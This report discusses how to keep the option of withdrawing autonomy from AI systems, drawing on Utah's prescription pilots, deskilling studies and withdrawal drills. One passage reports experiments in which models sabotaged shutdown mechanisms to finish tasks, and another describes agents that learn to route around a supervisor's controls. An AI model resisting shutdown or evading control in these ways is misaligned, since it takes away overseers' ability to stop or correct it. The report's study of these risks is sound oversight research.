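# Safeguards for Keeping the Option to Withdraw Autonomy from AI Systems

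## What it takes to withdraw autonomy from an AI system

A grant of autonomy is permission for an AI system to act in some role without a person approving each step. Withdrawal means ending or narrowing that permission once the system is in use. Whether this is possible depends on law, engineering, and how much people have come to rely on the system, although those who grant autonomy usually assume they could withdraw it later.

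In October 2025, Utah agreed to let software from Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, renew prescriptions. The signed agreement, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allows the system to authorize 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The arrangement looks easy to undo. It lasts 12 months, does not renew automatically, and allows either party to end it "at any time, and for any reason".

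The system gains autonomy in stages. At first, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, so there is little autonomy to withdraw. Later, physicians review renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the final phase they review only random samples.

If Utah reaches that final phase and then wants to withdraw the system's autonomy, someone must be able to stop the system, the service must be able to continue without it, and someone must have both the authority and the will to act.

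Stopping the software looks simple, although the state cannot turn it off directly. Termination removes Doctronic's protection from the licensing rules, so the company must turn off its software or face enforcement. That threat is probably enough to make a registered company with a business to lose comply.

The service is less certain to survive. Doctronic's proposal to the state said that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and it offered the system as a way to relieve the remaining physicians of refill work. If the plan succeeds, those physicians will fill the freed hours with other patients. If Utah then withdrew the system's autonomy, refills would go back to physicians who no longer have time for them.

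Utah had the authority to stop its AI prescription pilot, but within months it declined a request to do so. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, which has only an advisory role, signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot at once. The state refused the next day. The two officials responsible wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the AI office had "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if the pilot missed its safety benchmarks. They saw no need to use that authority while a physician was still checking every renewal. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had told a March meeting that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription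 program* (2026).

The refusal was defensible, given that physicians were approving everything. The state also narrowed the grant. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. It also now requires 250 renewals in each group of medications before that group can move to lighter review, instead of 250 in total. Still, a contract can only provide the power to cancel, and someone has to decide to use it.

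*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), cites a finding that only about 3% of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around that the rules require. In almost all cases, pilots continue the approach even though they have the means and authority to abandon it and are instructed to do so.

### Stopping, rolling back, substituting, returning the work

People use "switching it off" to mean several different things. Stopping a system only keeps it from acting. Rolling it back restores an earlier version or an earlier set of permissions, as Utah would do if it returned Doctronic from random sampling to full physician review. Substitution replaces a troublesome AI system with another one, without returning the work to people. Returning the work means people do the job again.

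Utah could now replace Doctronic fairly easily. It has since approved other companies for refills, and August AI, one of the three clinical pilots described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), handles the same 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals. Moving patients to August AI would be a good remedy for a fault in Doctronic's software, but it would not help if the fault is common to AI systems of this type or if the state decides that machines should not do this job.

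A much bigger stop, in June 2026, has the same limitation. Three days after the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages. The last was Fable 5's worldwide return on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter against the bypass that officials had cited. Perez uses the episode to show that the authority to stop an AI system is unsettled.

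The episode also shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model quickly, but it is poor evidence about returning work to people. Fable had been public for only three days, which left little time to build a service around it, and Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable abilities. Customers who lost Fable could switch to one of those models instead of giving the work back to people.

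Stopping a system can also cause damage. A running chemical plant keeps heat and pressure under control, so operators have to shut it down in a set order. According to Perez, AI agents pose a similar problem because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent.

### Pressure

Withdrawing autonomy from an AI system with plenty of notice and no objections is a weak test of whether people can do it under pressure. Five kinds of pressure make withdrawal hard when people need it: too little time, dependence on the system, rivals who keep their own systems autonomous, people who object, and an AI system that does not cooperate.

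Two of Perez's scenarios illustrate time and dependence. In one, a trading agent sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. In the other, an agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting that agent is not enough, because the plants take days to recover and people have no other supply.

Competition can discourage withdrawal even when it would cause no technical failures. A firm that goes back to slower human work while its competitors keep their AI systems may lose customers, and a government may similarly fear losing ground to other countries. Users, suppliers, or the company that runs the system can also object. Anthropic, for example, disputed the June order, arguing that the bypass was narrow and that nobody had shown any harm, but it complied.

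Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues, in over 100,000 trials across 13 models, found models sabotaging a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. Some did so in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The set-ups were artificial, and the models may have suspected a test. On a separate benchmark built from realistic, harmless scenarios, the misalignment rate for resisting shutdown was about 16%. A model's output does nothing until a program executes it, so whoever controls that program can revoke its passwords or cut its connection. People would prefer an AI system that accepts correction, restriction and shutdown by those responsible for it, a disposition researchers call corrigibility.

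### Why the option decays

A right to cancel can become much less useful over the course of an agreement, even if its wording never changes. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

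The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The same process makes the technology hard to remove, so both halves of the dilemma have one cause. Waiting for better evidence therefore reduces the freedom to act on it.

One of Utah's newer pilots reduces physician review in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue first-time acne prescriptions. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they go out. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month. At each stage the state learns more about the system and fewer people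 check it, but the state keeps the same right to cancel the pilot.

Collingridge also described a loop he called the hedging circle, in which energy planners build extra supply in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the extra supply, and demand grows. Something similar could happen with prescriptions. If renewals become quick and cheap, patients may ask for more of them, and physicians would then have more renewals to handle than before if the AI system's autonomy were withdrawn.

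His advice was to keep several technical options available, to prefer many small units to a few large ones, and to watch the "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Following it sacrifices some economies of scale. He counted competition among the obstacles, since competitors who are all improving the same technology stop exploring alternatives. Genus and Stirling object that he never worked out who counts as an affected party or how affected parties would get real influence over a decision. Utah's medical board, with 11 signatures and no vote, may be an example of a party without that influence.

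Controls on AI systems can decay in a way that controls on power stations do not, because an AI system can learn to work around them. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a group of AI agents that run deliveries. At first every delivery needs a freshly issued route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes. Then the agents learn to save old routes and to repair broken communication links. When the supervisor next withholds routes, the deliveries continue, so the control is "operable but ineffective". No agent has broken a rule, and the usual performance figures look excellent.

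They turn this into a test. For a system with history *h*, an intervention *J* is good enough only if

Risk(*J*) ≤ ε and Service(*J*) ≥ *u*

Here risk is the worst-case chance that the forbidden effect still happens, ε is the highest risk people will tolerate, and *u* is the minimum useful service they need. A total shutdown always meets the first condition but fails the second whenever people need any service. The supervisor keeps control only as long as at least one available intervention meets both. Han and Boyle want operators to check this before each update, because learning can remove the last such intervention without any visible failure. They also warn that a control may still work when the records are no longer enough to prove it, for example because nobody logged a transfer of authority. Their work is a research proposal built around an invented example, and they report no experiment.

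### What the option is worth

Keeping the option to withdraw autonomy costs money. It can mean paying staff to practice work that a machine already does, or turning down a convenient integration. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the chance that withdrawal is needed (*p*), the chance that it works when tried (*q*), the loss if the system stays (*L*), the loss from withdrawing it (*S*), and the cost of keeping the option (*c*).

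Without the option, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the loss is *S* if withdrawal works and *L* if it fails, and the upkeep falls due in any case, which gives *p* × (*q* × *S* + (1 − *q*) × *L*) + *c*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the value of the option:

value = *p* × *q* × (*L* − *S*) − *c*

In this example, *p* = 0.05 and, in any unit of money, *L* = 1000, *S* = 100 and *c* = 20. If withdrawal works eight times in ten (*q* = 0.8), the option is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 900 − 20 = 16. If it works four times in ten, the option is worth −2, and the owner would do better not to pay for the upkeep. The option breaks even when *q* is about 0.44.

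Dependence reduces the option's value by lowering *q* and raising *S*. Even if *q* stays at 0.8, increasing *S* from 100 to 600 reduces the value from 16 to −4. A very large possible loss increases the value. With *L* at 10,000 and *S* at 100, the option is worth 178 even when *q* is only 0.4, so a low chance of success is no reason to give up the option when the stakes are extreme.

The formula is crude because it leaves out the losses from withdrawing a system by mistake and assumes that a failed attempt does no extra harm. But it does show where the uncertainty matters. *q* is easy to overestimate because it is the chance that withdrawal works when somebody needs it, which usually means under pressure. Tests run only in calm conditions don't measure that chance.

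### How anyone could know q

The best evidence is a real withdrawal under pressure. The June 2026 episode qualifies, but while it was rushed and a company objected, there was very little dependence on the AI system. The next best evidence is an exercise, which can be realistic, but its organizers choose the day and everyone knows it will end.

The next weaker grade of evidence is the record of the same safeguard outside AI. Perez recounts two accidents on one escalator near Boston. In February 2026, riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, and an escalator is not an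 AI system, but the accidents do involve people facing a real decision. Argument alone, like the delivery example, is the weakest grade because it can show that a failure is possible but not how often to expect it.

These grades rank evidence by kind, but the pressures involved also matter. A demanding exercise can be more informative than a real withdrawal that nobody opposed.

Five proposals aim to keep *q* high. The most direct is a manual fallback, which means keeping enough staff, skills, tools and procedures to run a service without the AI system. A second is the withdrawal drill, a planned exercise in which operators switch the system off or roll it back while the service continues. A third is to limit integration depth, the number of processes, tools, records and habits that depend on the system, so that there is less to undo. A fourth is the tripwire, a measurable condition, fixed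 in advance, that obliges someone to restrict or stop a system. A tripwire based on what an AI model is able to do is called a capability threshold. The fifth is a sunset clause, which ends a law or permission on a set date unless someone renews it, so that doing nothing leads to withdrawal.

Some critics think all five will fail because people will hand over work and influence to AI step by step until they can no longer take them back, a process known as gradual disempowerment. Others object to the goal itself and argue that some grants of autonomy should not be revocable.

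## The case for keeping people able to do the work

Organizations that rely on an AI system often say that people will take over if it fails. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, argues that a manual fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". He writes mainly about British financial firms. He considers a fallback a control only if the firm employs enough people to run it, and those people can still work without the AI system and do so often enough to keep their skills. He calls the fallback "fictional" if the firm has shut down the old process or let it deteriorate.

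The idea comes from rules that British regulators already apply to banks, which are based on the assumption that systems will fail. Each firm must identify its important services, set a limit on tolerable disruption to each, and show that it could stay within those limits in a severe but plausible crisis. Most AI rules cover whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented, so a firm could satisfy all of them and still be unable to serve its customers if its only model supplier has an outage.

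Shelby therefore sorts AI systems by what would happen without them. A firm can replace a "substitutable" system with another model. If it loses a "degradable" one, it can keep the service going in reduced form, for instance with staff or older rule-based software. If it loses an "irreducible" one, it loses the service. For critical services, he puts substitutable and degradable systems in the same tier. That grouping makes sense when planning for outages, but replacing one model with another does not return the work to people.

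Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to provide the people they serve with a defined minimum of service whenever an AI system stops. Each sector's rules would set the minimum, which would be enough to triage patients, authorize payments or keep water flowing. Perez finds no such duty in existing law. American continuity rules for health data, the power grid and banks require plans for emergencies and recovery, but none requires the capacity to deliver the service without AI. The EU AI Act treats backup plans only as an optional way to make a system robust. Perez also wants the supervising authority to keep its own plan, so that the authority does not depend on a system it may have to stop.

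Keeping enough staff to handle a minimum share of the work costs far less than keeping enough to replace an AI system fully. Suppose a company receives 10,000 customer queries a day and one person can answer 50, so it needs 200 people. An AI system then takes over 9,000 of the queries, and the company keeps 20 people for the rest. If it withdraws the AI system, those 20 can answer one query in ten. A duty to be able to answer three in ten would require 60 people, 40 more than the company needs on a normal day. A duty to be able to answer all of them would require 200 people, or 180 more than it needs. The 40 could do other work in the meantime, provided they can drop it at short notice and still remember how to answer customers.

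### What a fallback consists of

Headcount is the easiest part of a fallback to measure and the most tempting to cut. Shelby gives the invented example of a bank whose AI assistant answers customers, with a staffed contact center as the fallback. He warns that the bank could shrink the contact center below the size the fallback requires. Each cut saves money immediately and causes no trouble until someone withdraws the assistant. Utah's fallback for prescription renewals could shrink without any layoffs, as physicians fill the time the AI frees up with other work.

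Tools disappear when somebody decides to stop paying for them. In another of Shelby's examples, a payments firm replaces its rule-based software for spotting suspicious transactions with a machine-learning model. The firm can go back to the old software if it keeps it and maintains the rules. If it decommissions the software, the model becomes irreducible, even if the firm's paperwork still lists a fallback.

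People also need information that stays available if the AI system goes down. A nurse who knows how to give a drug, for example, still has to know which patient gets which dose. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records where an AI agent cannot reach them, and test whether they can restore those copies.

An organization can lose skills without anyone deciding to cut them. Staff who are still employed and qualified may not notice that they have become worse at a job they no longer do. New staff may never learn the job, so keeping people as a fallback also requires continually training new staff by having them do the work themselves.

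### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the standard account of why automation has this effect. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator must then do whatever the designer could not automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it goes wrong.

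Taking over is hard for someone who has stopped practicing. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth. Bainbridge points out that a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now be inexperienced. Such an operator also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. People usually take over because something is already wrong, which takes more skill than running the process on an ordinary day.

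An operator who has to act quickly in an emergency will also lack a sense of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Watching the automatic system all day is a poor substitute, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

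Bainbridge anticipated the pipeline problem. The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, and she worried that the plants relied on skills later operators would never acquire. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value knowing they can take over.

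Lisanne Bainbridge's final irony in "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. As an AI system improves, the chance of needing to withdraw its autonomy seems to fall while the cost of keeping people ready to take over rises, so budget committees are likely to cut the training.

### How fast skill fades

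Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, supported by studies of industrial operators. Aviation offers more direct tests. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in flying by instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognizing abnormal situations.

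Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at NASA and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, but only two said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) switched off.

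The pilots could still fly by hand. During the arrival phase, those flying without either aid strayed too far from an assigned speed in 15% of cases, against 8% with the autopilot on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the old radio equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use it. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error.

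Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that warns crews about faulty instruments. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, every pilot said something was wrong, yet 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session did worse on this task and on navigation.

The experiment did not measure the pilots' earlier skills, so it cannot prove that they were once better. The copilot was working for the researchers and had been told not to point out mistakes, some of which a real crew would probably have caught. Still, the pattern matches the 1971 result. It suggests that people may struggle to take work back from AI, because AI systems mostly do cognitive work and cognitive skills seem to fade first.

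The best-known evidence about AI itself comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations that find at least one is a standard measure of a doctor's skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

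The study is weaker evidence of deskilling than its popularity as an example suggests. The centers did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, 1,382 against 795. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments carried by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the higher workload may have caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues list the same problem among their limitations. They attribute the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists.

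Two other figures in the paper are reasons for caution. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. That gap could be due to chance or to a change in the patients or working conditions, but it could also mean that doctors had become worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about 0.06 per examination in both periods.

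A Norwegian trial with a better design for this question found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

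| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the differing results don't come from rival research groups. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect, if real, may last only while doctors are still using AI on other days.

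That would be encouraging, because withdrawal means the AI is gone for good. But the trial is too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, about the size of the Polish drop. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. The results are also averages over months, so a bad first fortnight would hardly show up.

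In some jobs, the first two weeks after an AI system is withdrawn matter most. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept that people relearn a lost skill much faster than they first learned it, but argue that an emergency does not allow even that much time. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, but it explains how people can be able to recover a skill and still lack it when someone withdraws the AI system.

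In both colonoscopy studies, the AI drew boxes on a screen while a doctor held the instrument and made every decision, so neither study tested autonomy in the sense used here. A system that did the whole job would leave its former operators with much less practice, more like the pilots who stopped flying. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. There is therefore little medical evidence either for or against skill loss from AI.

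Evidence on trainees is thinner still. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study used existing records and covered only six doctors. The result suggests that AI can work as a teacher, at least when trainees still do the procedure themselves, unlike the trainees Bainbridge worried about.

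### Running by hand after cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have forced large organizations to work by hand without warning, while an attacker was working against them. The attacks disabled ordinary computers rather than AI systems, but they tested manual fallbacks more severely than any simulator can.

On December 23, 2015, hackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also wrecked the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers from the control room. Crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand, and power returned within one to six hours. The control centers took much longer to recover, and Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* that workers were still operating breakers by hand more than two months later. The companies could restore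 power this way because they had equipment that people could operate by hand and crews who knew how to do it.

The Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro had more mixed results. In March 2019 it was hit by ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, and it refused to pay. Its smelters kept running with more manual work. The division that presses aluminum into shaped parts fell to about half its normal output in the first days and was back to 70–80% after a week, though one of its units was still almost at a standstill. The BBC reported that retired workers came back to help run some production lines the old way, and that many other lines stopped. Hydro put the cost at 550 to 650 million kroner for the first half of the year, roughly 65 to 75 million dollars.

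By luck, the retirees who had run the lines before the computers did were still alive, nearby and willing to help. An organization that hands work to AI for twenty years will have no such people to call on.

Hospitals do worst when they lose their computer systems. In October 2020, a cyberattack cut the University of Vermont Medical Center off from its electronic records for almost a month. Staff worked on paper, tried to reconstruct chemotherapy plans from memory, and sent hundreds of cancer patients away. Hannah Neprash and two colleagues at the University of Minnesota later used records from Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, to compare US hospitals before and during ransomware attacks. The number of patients treated fell by 17–25% in the first week. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100.

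These cases could overstate or understate how disruptive it would be to withdraw AI. A ransomware attack disables records, telephones and laboratory systems all at once, whereas a hospital that switched off one AI system would keep its other systems. The Minnesota figures are therefore too pessimistic. But all of these organizations still employed the people who did the work. An organization that has already cut those jobs would start from a worse position than Hydro did.

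### What it costs, and what nobody can do by hand

The obvious objection is that practice costs money and makes the service worse while it lasts. Staff who practice a job that a machine already does are not doing something else, and customers or patients served on a practice day may get a poorer result. (Whether people are by now less safe than the AI in some jobs is a separate argument, taken up later.)

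The Norwegian figures allow a rough estimate of how much detection would suffer if doctors sometimes worked without the AI. Among less experienced doctors, the AI raised the share of examinations that found a larger polyp by 7.6 percentage points. If they worked without it one day in five, their average would fall by about 1.5 points. For experienced doctors the AI made no measurable difference, so days without it would lower their detection rate little or not at all. The doctors who most need the practice are also the ones whose patients would lose most. Simulators avoid this problem where good ones exist, but they cost money.

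Supporters can answer that skilled staff are useful even before an organization withdraws autonomy from an AI system. Shelby warns that AI systems often fail by getting gradually worse while still responding on time, so every availability monitor shows a healthy service. Someone who can still do the job is more likely to notice the decline. Practice still costs money, and an organization that could switch off its AI system tomorrow with little harm should probably spend very little on it, while a hospital or a water company should spend a good deal more.

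A harder objection is that people cannot do some AI work at the same scale. However many people a bank hires, they cannot check every card payment in the second before it clears. The case for manual fallback is weaker here. For irreducible systems, Shelby relies on planning an exit and making the supplier easier to replace, a form of substitution that leaves the work with AI.

Two other answers preserve more of the original idea. One is to keep an older, simpler tool, such as the payments firm's rule-based software, and enough people who can run it. The other is Perez's minimum, in which the bank may be unable to check every payment by hand but could let small payments through and hold large ones for staff to review. For a related case where neither is possible, Bainbridge's rule was that nobody should build a process that can fail too fast for people to respond if no reliable automatic response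 exists and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Applied to AI, the rule would mean refusing some grants of autonomy at the start. Few organizations would find that attractive, but it is much easier than discovering during a withdrawal that no fallback exists.

### How often to practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, and using simulators where that is unrealistic. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call for scheduled periods of colonoscopy work or simulation with the AI off, in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. They prefer to describe what happened in Poland as "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practice a task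 less when a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other things. They think this is harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong.

The Polish study supports these proposals less than it seems to. Its doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after AI was introduced. Either their skill declined despite far more unaided work than any hospital would schedule as practice, or it did not decline and the study gives no reason to schedule practice. In its reply to the letter, the Polish team said it had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should come next.

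The pilot studies are a better guide to timing. Cognitive skills had clearly faded after four months without practice, and the 1971 experiment did not test whether they had faded sooner. People who may have to diagnose faults or plan the work themselves should therefore practice at least about every three months. Well-learned manual skills need practice less often. American aviation rules make a similar distinction. A pilot who has not flown for almost two years may still fly alone by sight, but the right to fly by instruments lapses after six months.

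What people practice probably matters as much as how often they practice. In the NASA simulator, pilots whose airlines had them practice puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covered only a few familiar faults. Sessions should therefore include problems that the staff have not seen before. The NASA pilots had all first learned to fly without automation, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold for pilots who never do. New staff would need to do the job unaided for a period before occasional practice could maintain their skills. A further step is to rehearse withdrawing a whole system, including the handovers and the decisions about who gives the order.

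The three-month figure is extrapolated from a handful of pilots to jobs that may be quite different, such as approving loans or renewing prescriptions. Its evidence is the record of the same safeguard outside AI, which is the second-weakest grade on the scale used earlier. The cyberattacks provide evidence of the same grade, but they involved real pressure. They support the broader claim that organizations that still had capable people and usable equipment kept at least part of their service going. None of these studies compared one practice schedule with another.

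## The case for rehearsing withdrawal

Staff who can still do an AI system's work can take over only if the organization can hand the work back to them. Someone has to switch off the system, assign its tasks to staff and give them the records they need, and an organization that has never tried this does not know whether it can. KPMG (2026), an accounting and advisory firm, surveyed 150 British banking executives and found that 93% believed they could keep the business running through a large-scale AI disruption. Yet 26% had never run a scenario test for the failure of AI-enabled systems, and another 47% had run only one. KPMG sells advice on this subject, so it has a reason to stress the gap between confidence and testing, but the executives supplied the figures themselves.

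Supporters of withdrawal drills argue that only a drill reveals the dependencies nobody wrote down. People write a fallback plan from what they know about a system, so the plan leaves out whatever they have forgotten. The American Banker opinion piece *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* describes banks whose plans still list manual reviews, even though they cut back those older processes when they streamlined their work around AI.

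On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the main database by mistake, and the company discovered that most of its backups did not work. The regular backups did not exist because the backup program had been failing, and this had gone unnoticed because the mail system rejected the warnings. Another kind of backup had never been running on the database servers. GitLab recovered only because an engineer happened to have made a copy for another purpose about six hours earlier. The site was still down for about 18 hours and lost about 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. A routine attempt to restore the database would have exposed the problem.

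Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made a failure worse by rolling back its software. On August 1, 2012, it started using new order-routing software, but a technician had left the old code on one of its eight servers. On that server, the setting meant to turn on a new feature instead turned on a long-abandoned trading function, which sent out a flood of unwanted orders. Staff guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the other seven servers, which then began sending unwanted orders too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US market regulator later found that the firm had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident.

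These cases show that a recovery method can seem sound until someone needs it. They are famous because recovery went badly, so they are no guide to how often untested recoveries fail.

### How a drill works

Suppose the invented company from the previous section keeps 60 people, each able to answer 50 queries a day, so that it can handle 3,000 of its 10,000 daily queries without its AI system. Of these, 20 work on the customer desk and 40 have other jobs. On paper, the company meets its target exactly.

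Organizers of a drill choose a service, such as answering customers, rather than a piece of software, because several AI tools may contribute to one service and customers only notice whether they get a correct answer in time.

Next, the organizers set the longest disruption they can tolerate. They also need an error limit, because a service can be available but wrong. Shelby recommends defining in advance the level of error that counts as failure. The company might require 3,000 answers on the first day, with no more than 5% of them wrong. It should also decide who can call off the drill, and at what point, so that a failed exercise doesn't become a real emergency.

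Then someone switches off the AI. Cutting its access is better than asking staff to ignore it, since people who are falling behind will be tempted to use a tool still on their screens.

During the drill, the organizers measure how long the AI takes to stop, how long people take to start, how many queries they answer and how many answers are wrong. Suppose the 40 people in other jobs need two hours to hand over their usual work and log in. In the remaining six hours of an eight-hour day, each can answer 37.5 queries. The total is

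20 × 50 + 40 × 37.5 = 2,500

The company misses its target by 500 queries even though it has the right number of trained people. It could train 14 more people, or find out why logging in takes so long. If the cause is expired passwords, the fix may cost almost nothing. The company then has to repeat the drill, because the fix is also untested.

One success gives little assurance. If a withdrawal works with probability *q*, the chance that *n* separate drills all succeed is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times. The lowest value of *q* that is still believable at the usual 95% confidence level is therefore

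*q*(min) = 0.05^(1/*n*)

After one successful drill, that value is 0.05, so a bank that has passed a single test can rule out only very low values of *q*. After four successes in a row it is 0.47, and after ten it is 0.74. In the worked example at the start of this report, keeping the option to withdraw was worth its cost only if *q* was above about 0.44, so the owner would need four straight successes to be confident that *q* was high enough.

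The calculation assumes that drills resemble real withdrawals, which critics doubt. It also understates the value of failed drills. A failed drill produces a list of faults to repair, which is probably more useful than the estimate of *q*.

### Talking it through or switching it off

The easiest exercise to run is a tabletop, in which people talk through what they would do. It can reveal that two managers each think the other gives the order, but it can't reveal an empty backup folder, because everyone assumes that the backups work. Testing that assumption requires a live drill, in which the system is actually switched off.

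Live drills can also be announced or unannounced. Staff who know the date can reread the procedures, clear their backlogs and avoid taking that day off. This makes the drill safer, but its results overstate how well staff would cope without warning. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested the effect of surprise on 18 airline pilots in a simulator in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The pilots responded well to emergencies such as a stall when these were presented as they were in training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and less consistent.

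An unannounced live drill is the most informative kind, but also the most dangerous. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members worried a kill switch could stop a faulty system but also hold up payments across the financial system. A hospital could hardly switch off a system that doctors rely on without warning them.

A sensible compromise is to begin with a tabletop exercise, then run an announced live drill on a small part of the service, such as one branch or one hospital ward. After that succeeds, the organizers can tell staff that a drill will happen sometime in the next month, without giving the date. Staff then know enough to keep patients or customers safe, but they cannot arrange their week around the drill.

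### What internet firms and banks already test

Large internet firms have broken their own systems on purpose for years. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are around to respond. It later rehearsed losing all the servers in a region. When Amazon's data centers in Virginia had a serious failure in September 2015, Netflix was disrupted only briefly and credited the rehearsals. Google has run a company-wide disaster exercise since 2006, which has included treating its California headquarters as unreachable.

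These are the companies' own accounts, and nobody knows how they would have done without the practice. The tests are also easier than withdrawing AI, because when Chaos Monkey shuts down a server, a nearly identical one takes over its work. People who take over from an AI system work differently and far more slowly.

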